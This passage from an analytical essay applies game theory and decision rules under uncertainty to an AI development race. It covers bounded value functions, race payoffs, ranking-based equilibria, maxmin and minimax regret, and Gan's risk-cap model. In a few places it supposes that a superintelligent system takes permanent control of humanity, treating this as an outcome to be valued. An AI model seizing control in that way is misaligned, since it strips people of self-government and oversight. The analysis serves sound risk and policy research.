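If a player's value function has an upper limit of 1 and gives a future with 10¹⁶ lives a value of 0.9999, a future with 10⁵² lives can add at most 0.0001. The player would not gamble the first future for the second if the risk of losing it were above 0.01 per cent.

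With a bounded function, however, the best choice can depend on people the choice does not affect. Suppose a player can save 10 billion lives for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of saving 10 trillion. If nobody else ever lives, the certain option has a slightly higher expected value, 0.0099 compared with 0.0091. If 100 trillion other people live elsewhere in the universe, the gamble's expected value is about nine times that of the certain option. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes this objection. It adds that a bounded function behaves almost like an unbounded one in a very large universe, so the bound may not prevent the problem it was meant to solve.

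*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that a lower limit on value is much less plausible than an upper one, since ten times as much suffering seems far worse. But if value has only an upper limit, a tiny chance of a vast and terrible future could outweigh every good one, and extinction might then look better than survival. An analyst who sets an upper limit must therefore also decide how to value very bad futures.

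### Futures between extinction and success

Humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have achieved. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines existential catastrophe to include permanent stagnation, a technologically advanced civilisation with deep and lasting flaws, and the later ruin of a civilisation that had done well. In one example in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a superintelligent system takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves humans much as people preserve giant pandas.

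How bad this would be depends on what a player values. People alive at the time might be healthy and comfortable, so a player who counts only their welfare might see a small loss or even a gain. A player who values human self-government might think it nearly as bad as extinction. If the AI systems could have good lives, a player who holds the total view might count their welfare too.

These differences can change the game. Suppose a side that builds superintelligence alone has a 90 per cent chance of success, worth 1, an 8 per cent chance of permanently losing control to a system that keeps people alive, and a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, which costs 20. If losing control costs L, building alone is worth

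**0.9 − 0.08L − 0.02 × 20 = 0.5 − 0.08L**

This is positive as long as L is below 6.25. In the LessWrong post's model, a side that thinks losing control is a quarter as bad as extinction (L = 5) is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a side that thinks it is half as bad (L = 10) is in a stag hunt. The largest survey of AI researchers asked for a single probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so its results do not show how much of the 10 per cent applies to each.

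Intermediate futures also create problems for maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb. In another example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If an ordinary future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government is still the better choice under maxipok, because only the probability of avoiding catastrophe counts.

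The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is unlikely, partly because groups with different values may divide the future's resources among themselves. A race could change that division without changing the chance of extinction, and a payoff matrix with only one number for success leaves this out.

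### Whether winning could be worth more than extinction costs

People who argue for restraint often assume that the loss from extinction is many times larger than the gain from success. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the loss is about 19 times the gain (325 against 16.7). But a player who places no limit on the value of the long-run future could judge the gain to be far larger than the loss, if restraint leads to a modest future on Earth and success to a civilisation that fills the galaxy.

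Thorstad's model can produce this result even without a larger population. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century from other causes, and a successful superintelligence would lower it to 0.1 per cent. The future is then worth 4 centuries if humanity never builds one and 999 if it succeeds. The highest acceptable risk from building is therefore 1 − 4/999, or 99.6 per cent, so in this case great concern for the long-run future would be a reason to build.

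That conclusion assumes that restraint lasts for ever. If people could build a safe system after a century of research, waiting would be worth 800 centuries, because humanity would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the delay, and the cutoff would fall to 20 per cent. If the delay lasted only ten years, and other risks were spread evenly over the century, the cutoff would be about 2 per cent. When the future is this valuable, the speed of progress hardly matters in itself, so a player should delay for as long as each year of waiting removes more risk than it adds.

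A vast future does not necessarily make winning valuable, either. A government that cares equally about all future people would gain almost as much from its rival's success as from its own, provided the rival would treat those people well, so it would have little reason to take risks to finish first. Winning has vast value only to a player who thinks its own values would lead to a far better future than its rival's, and a rival with different values may think the same about itself.

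### Governments that share forecasts but not values

Suppose two governments agree that building superintelligence now carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and that a safe version will be available later. They accept all the numbers in the earlier example about people not yet born. One counts only people alive now, so its cutoff is 50 per cent, while the other counts total welfare, so its cutoff is 0.4 per cent. In the LessWrong post's model, the first government builds regardless of what its rival does. The second prefers that neither build, but it builds too because it knows the first will.

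More research on the risk would help the two governments only if it raised their shared estimate above 50 per cent. The second government could instead raise the first's payoff from restraint by sharing medicine that extends lives without superintelligence. But in the example, the medicine would have to provide more than 36 of the 40 extra years to bring the first government's cutoff below 5 per cent.

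A single government may also be uncertain about these moral questions. If it gave a weight of 90 per cent to the view that only living people count and 10 per cent to the total view, its cutoff would be 3.7 per cent. This is much closer to the total view's 0.4 per cent than to the other view's 50, because the larger population dominates the average even at a low weight. The calculation assumes that a good year is worth the same on both views. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that philosophers have not agreed on how to compare value between moral theories, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

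One objection is that real decision-makers have much shorter horizons. Voters and politicians rarely give much weight to people who might live in a million years, and no government has chosen a weapons policy by multiplying 10⁵² future lives by a tiny probability. The objection is convincing when the goal is prediction, because predicting whether two states will race doesn't require settling how many people could live in space.

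However, the danger still matters over a short horizon. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. In his 2025 slides, Jones reports ten million simulations in which the risk of extinction from AI ranged from 0 to 2 per cent and the effect of spending on that risk also varied. When future generations were given no value, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to lower it.

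A short horizon does not determine the highest acceptable risk either. With no weight on people not yet born, that risk is still 50 per cent in the example above and 97 per cent in Bostrom's simplest calculation. It would be far lower for people who expected AI to make them richer but not to lengthen their lives. It also depends on how long the decision-maker expects to live. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a person with 40 years left should accept a 44 per cent risk of death for the chance of 1,400 more years. A leader with ten years left should accept a 76 per cent risk.

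## What can be concluded without exact payoffs

An analyst who cannot assign an exact payoff to extinction may still know how a player ranks the possible outcomes, or roughly how large and how small the loss could plausibly be. Sometimes that is enough to identify the game or choose a policy.

### Conclusions from rankings

Ordinal payoffs show only how each player ranks the outcomes, so a conclusion follows from them if it holds for any numbers that keep the same ranking. The ranking is enough to identify dominant choices, which are best whatever the other player does. It is also enough to find pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random, because this only requires checking whether any player could reach an outcome it ranks higher by changing its own choice.

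The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) ranks outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity. Overfishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas but turn into stag hunts as the damage grows, because mutual cooperation becomes each player's best outcome. The post predicts no such change for AGI, because a lead in AI does not run out as a fish stock does and there may be no later rounds. For each player, racing alone stays at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, so both race, although that outcome ranks worst for humanity.

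This argument uses no exact payoffs, but where racing alone ranks depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. According to the post, if a racer is likely to lose control of its AI, racing alone may be worth closer to 1 than 4, which would make the game more like a stag hunt.

Rankings also fail to determine mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. In the game of Chicken, two sides in a crisis can each stand firm or back down, and both rank war, which follows if both stand firm, as the worst outcome. Suppose standing firm alone is worth 3, mutual retreat 2 and backing down alone 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each side stands firm just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its choices:

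| Value of war to each side | Chance that each stands firm | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 25% |
| **−8** | 10% | 1% |
| **−98** | 1% | 0.01% |

The ranking is the same in every row. An analyst who knew only the ranking could tell that it is an equilibrium for one side to stand firm while the other backs down, but not how likely war is if both sides randomise.

A ranking also doesn't determine which outcome has the highest total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3 and S = 0, the players get a total of 6 if both cooperate. If only one defects, their total is 4 when T is 4 and 10 when T is 10.

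This matters for GT-HarmBench, the benchmark of Cobben and colleagues, which scores AI models on how often they choose the actions with the highest total payoff. Fifteen models did so in 61 per cent of cases on average. A language model had invented the payoffs, so Cobben and colleagues replaced them 1,000 times with other numbers ranked in the same order. In four of the six games, the best outcome never changed, because both players prefer some coordinated outcome to every uncoordinated one. In Chicken, it changed in 67 per cent of the redraws. A third of the Chicken scenarios, like the example above, had an exact tie between mutual cooperation and a lone defection, which almost any new numbers would break.

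The best outcome never changed in the prisoner's dilemma either, but there Cobben and colleagues allowed only new payoffs that kept 2R above T + S. All 490 of the original scenarios met this condition by a wide margin, but this reflects the numbers the language model tends to write and isn't evidence that real arms races meet the condition. Redrawing the payoffs lowered the AI models' scores by 8 points on average but hardly changed their order, so the benchmark is better evidence of how the models rank on cooperation than of how often they reach the best outcome.

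### Mixed equilibria without numbers

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer conjectured that defining mixed equilibria from rankings "cannot be done without access to cardinal utilities". In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do it using voting theory. Each player ranks its own choices for each combination of choices the other players might make. Each ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by the probability of that combination, and the player's best response is the choice that wins under some voting rule. In equilibrium, every player uses only winning choices.

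Suppose a rival in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 25 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 45 per cent. The player's ballot against rock ranks paper first, rock second and scissors third, and the ballots against paper and scissors follow the same logic. The Borda count, a common voting rule, gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Weighted by how often the rival plays each move, rock averages 1.15 points, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.8, so rock is the best response. Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for Borda and many other rules, roughly those that produce a tie at the point where the winner changes.

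However, the ballots don't record how much is at stake, so the method leaves out the payoff that matters most in a catastrophe. When a player has only two choices, Borda selects whichever is better against more than half of the rival's play. In the stag hunt, a hunter would therefore need 50 per cent confidence that the other will hunt stag, whether a hare is worth 3 or 1. Using the cardinal payoffs, the hunter would need 75 per cent confidence if a hare is worth 3 and 25 per cent if it is worth 1. In the Chicken example, the chance of war would be 25 per cent in every row.

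Gemp and colleagues also calculated how far their equilibria might be from those of a game with hidden cardinal payoffs. If each player's payoffs are scaled to add up to 1 against any choice by the rival, a player using one simple learning procedure might still gain up to 0.75 by switching, compared with up to 0.5 if the procedure used the actual payoffs. The method is more useful where people can state rankings and the stakes are moderate. Gemp and colleagues applied it to 115 elections in which groups of four chose a leader, and found that the votes of about 30 per cent of the groups formed an equilibrium given their stated preferences.

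### Ranges of payoffs

A range lets an analyst use some information about the size of a payoff without claiming to know the exact number. Analysts usually choose the lowest and highest plausible values of each uncertain quantity, find the equilibria at every combination of these extremes (the corners), and report what holds at every corner.

Take a race in which both sides bear the added danger if either one races, as in the RAND model. A side that races alone gains between 2 and 4 from its better chance of winning. A catastrophe would cost each side 20. With mutual restraint at 0, racing alone is worth:

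| Probability of catastrophe added by racing | 5% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain of 2** | 1 | −3 | −4 | −6 |
| **Gain of 4** | 3 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

If the added probability is between 25 and 40 per cent, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint at all four corners, so the game is a stag hunt throughout. The confidence each side needs in the other's restraint still varies from 25 to 80 per cent. If the range is instead 5 to 30 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 30.

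Even with the range of 5 to 30 per cent, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing at every corner, so both would gain from an agreement that both kept. A penalty of more than 3 for racing alone would make mutual restraint an equilibrium at every corner. Negotiators could therefore design a treaty for the worst corner without agreeing on which game they are playing.

*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) formalises a similar idea by treating each payoff as an interval and comparing intervals at both ends. With an added probability of 25 to 40 per cent, racing alone is worth between −6 and −1, so restraint is better at both ends. With 5 to 30 per cent, racing alone is worth between −4 and 3, and restraint is better at only one end. Comparing ends can mislead if the same unknown affects both choices. Suppose one choice is worth 0 in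 a safe world and 10 in a dangerous one, while another is worth 11 in the safe world and 1 in the dangerous one. The second choice's interval, 1 to 11, is higher at both ends than the first's, 0 to 10, but the second choice is much worse in the dangerous world.

*Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) proves a stronger result for two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If the true payoffs lie between known corner matrices, an analyst can calculate an interval that contains each side's expected payoff from best play, even for a game with several stages. This result does not apply to a race that might end in a shared catastrophe, because both sides can lose.

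Checking only the corners is safe in the example above because racing becomes steadily less attractive as the danger rises. The method can fail when a quantity has its largest effect in the middle of its range. For example, a head start may be worth little if AGI proves very easy, since the rival catches up at once, or very hard, since neither side succeeds. If the expected harm is 3, and the gain from racing is 1 at both extremes but 4 in between, the game is a stag hunt at the corners and a prisoner's dilemma in the middle. Checking only the corners would miss the prisoner's dilemma.

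An analyst can also use evidence that some payoffs are more likely than others. Pieroth and Bichler treat uncertain payoffs as a collection of games, each with its own probability, and calculate how often each combination of choices would occur in the long run as players adapt. In their contest over a prize, if one rival values the prize highly and the other mainly fears defeat, the first fights and the second yields. The method gives a probability for each kind of behaviour only if the analyst can supply probabilities for the payoffs.

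### Rules for unknown probabilities

Economists call a choice ambiguous when the decision-maker does not know the probabilities of the outcomes. Under the maxmin rule, the decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected payoff across the range of possible probabilities and chooses the option for which it is highest. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker finds how far each option's expected payoff falls short of the best available at each probability, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

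Suppose a government would gain 4 from racing alone, trusts its rival to hold back, and puts the added probability of catastrophe between 5 and 30 per cent:

| | Payoff at 5% | Payoff at 30% | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A government using maxmin holds back, while one using minimax regret races, even if both accept every number in this table.

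Maxmin depends here only on the top of the range. If that is above 20 per cent, the government holds back, however unlikely it thinks that value is. But maxmin can also lead the government to race if it is unsure what its rival will do. The worst payoff is −6 if both race and −10 if the government holds back while its rival races. A government that guards against the worst case in both the range and its rival's choice therefore races, even though it fears a catastrophe.

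In this example, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the middle of the range, 17.5 per cent, which is below the cutoff of 20. Its answer can also depend on options that the government rejects. Suppose the government could also build defences worth −5 if the danger is 5 per cent and 2 if it is 30. Their largest regret is 8, so the rule rejects them. But racing now falls short of the best option by 4 when the danger is high, so the rule recommends holding back, which has a largest regret of 3, instead of racing.

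*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposed using minimax regret to choose climate policy, so that planners do not have to decide how much weight to give each climate model. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added a range of discount rates to cover both empirical and ethical disagreement. Its analysis points to a fairly low discount rate of 2 per cent.

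Low discount rates have a large influence on this rule, as the earlier choice of whether to pay 10 today to prevent a loss of 100 in a century shows. At 1 per cent, the loss has a present value of 37, so refusing to pay has a regret of 27. At 7 per cent, the present value is only 0.1, so paying has a regret of 9.9. A planner who considers every rate from 1 to 7 per cent will therefore pay, because paying has the smaller maximum regret. If the range begins at 2 per cent instead, the maximum regret from refusing falls to about 4, and the planner will refuse.

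In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes an approach that relies less on a single formula. Analysts propose a strategy and use computer models to test it against a wide range of futures, with thousands to millions of runs according to slides by Lempert. They identify the conditions in which the strategy does badly, show decision-makers the trade-offs, and look for a better one. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on a problem like climate change.

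In the race example, this might lead analysts to consider a slower pace with stronger safeguards, worth 1.5 if the danger is 5 per cent and −0.5 if it is 30 per cent. If the government wants a payoff that never falls below −1 and is never more than 2 below the best available, only the slower pace qualifies. If it insists on never falling below 0, only holding back qualifies. The result therefore depends heavily on what the government counts as acceptable. In a race, analysts also have to model the rival's response, because a rival may change its behaviour when it sees which strategy the government has chosen.

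### A cap on risk and a deadline on delay

A government might want to promise both that the risk from AI development will stay below a monthly cap and that development will not fall too far behind a rival's. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates when a government can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan assumes, as in the AI Futures Project's example, that full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

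The cap on the hazard rate is 4.9 per cent a month for three companies combined, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research, which lowers all later hazards. Gan expresses the productivity of safety research as a multiple of a value fitted to the AI Futures Project's example. At a productivity of 1, a month of the usual effort reduces every later hazard by 8.3 per cent.

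Without any safety research, merely operating the final system would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, high enough for a catastrophe to occur within 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At a productivity of 1, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has at most 30 months, so productivity must be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57. In general, the lowest productivity at which both promises could hold is

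**ln(h / c) / (m × T)**

where *h* is the final system's hazard without safety research, *c* is the cap, *m* is the fastest rate at which a lab can build safety knowledge at a productivity of 1 (0.236 a month), and T is the time available. Below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises.

This bound is generous, because a lab that spent all 30 months on safety would never develop anything. Gan therefore also examines a policy that a lab could carry out, in which it does only safety research for 12 months and then follows its original development path a year late. Because the supply of computing power quadruples in a year, development then takes an eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half, and the lab spends the rest on safety. Under this policy, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. It remains open whether any policy would allow this at a productivity between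 0.57 and 0.69. If half of the early safety knowledge became obsolete as systems improved, the productivity required under Gan's policy would rise to 1.07.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. This understates the benefit, because the 75 per cent figure is based on a productivity of 1, at which the policy's risk would be only 2 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would receive over five years under full speed, and all of the value they would receive in the first two.

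Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, so readers can weigh them by their own values. Cutting the risk by 67 percentage points while losing 13 per cent of five years' services is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be at least a fifth as bad as losing all those services. The two bounds on productivity stay the same if the full-speed risk is only 5 per cent and the cap falls in proportion. The policy would then lower the risk by just under 5 points, and a catastrophe would have to be about three times as bad as losing all those services to justify it. Most people would surely think extinction worse than that, so they could support the policy in this model without agreeing on the value of the future.

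Keeping the two promises is not enough to make development safe. If the hazard stayed at the cap for 30 months, the total risk of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. Doing the safety research early lowers it to 8 per cent.

A cap can even increase the total risk if safety research is weak, because labs then spend longer operating dangerous systems. Gan compared several policies under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger, adjusting each policy to use a year of delay:

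| Policy | Least favourable result | Most favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers** | Risk falls by 15 points | Risk falls by 71 points |
| **A 12-month pause devoted partly to safety research** | Risk falls by 21 points | Risk falls by 68 points |
| **A monthly cap on risk** | Risk rises by 24 points | Risk falls by 74 points |

A planner looking for a policy that does acceptably in every scenario would prefer minimum shares or the pause to the cap, although the cap has the best single result. These scenarios all assume that the productivity of safety research is at least 0.25. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by about 5 points.

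Whether the cap raises or lowers the risk also depends on what the analyst holds constant. With a productivity of 0.5, if the analyst keeps the risk of full-speed development at 75 per cent, the cap raises it to 82 per cent. If the analyst keeps the underlying hazards the same instead, weaker safety research raises the full-speed risk to 94 per cent, and the cap lowers it to 88 per cent. Development misses the deadline in both cases.

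### The choice of ranges and limits

One objection is that all these methods move the hard judgement somewhere else. Someone still has to choose the top and bottom of a range, the set of probabilities for maxmin, the standard for what is acceptable in robust decision making, or the voting rule for an equilibrium based on rankings. Players can argue over these choices for the same reasons that they argue over payoffs. Under maxmin, for example, the decision to race depends on whether the set includes a probability above 20 per cent, so a government that wants to race has a reason to exclude such probabilities and an opponent has a reason to include one.

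Widening the range of risk estimates until everybody accepts it would not determine which game is being played. A range that included both LeCun's near-zero estimate of the risk from AI and Yampolskiy's 99 per cent would be consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt for almost any plausible stakes.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) proposes that experts, decision-makers and the public analyze problems together, using many models. At least within one country, this could reveal when someone has chosen a range to suit their interests. Rival states would find it harder to work together this way, since each has reasons to hide what it believes. In *Credible Climate Planning*, Manski accepts that research may never fully establish what policies do, and that disagreements about values may persist. He still expects careful study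 of choice under uncertainty to reduce misunderstandings in climate debates.

The objection is most serious when a conclusion depends on where a range ends. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so a regulator who declares that it cannot be below 0.7 has all but decided that Gan's two promises are compatible. The objection is weaker when people with different estimates reach the same conclusion. In the race example, one analyst might put the added risk at 25 per cent and another at 40, but both would call the game a stag hunt. They would need to settle their disagreement only if new evidence brought one estimate below 20 per cent.
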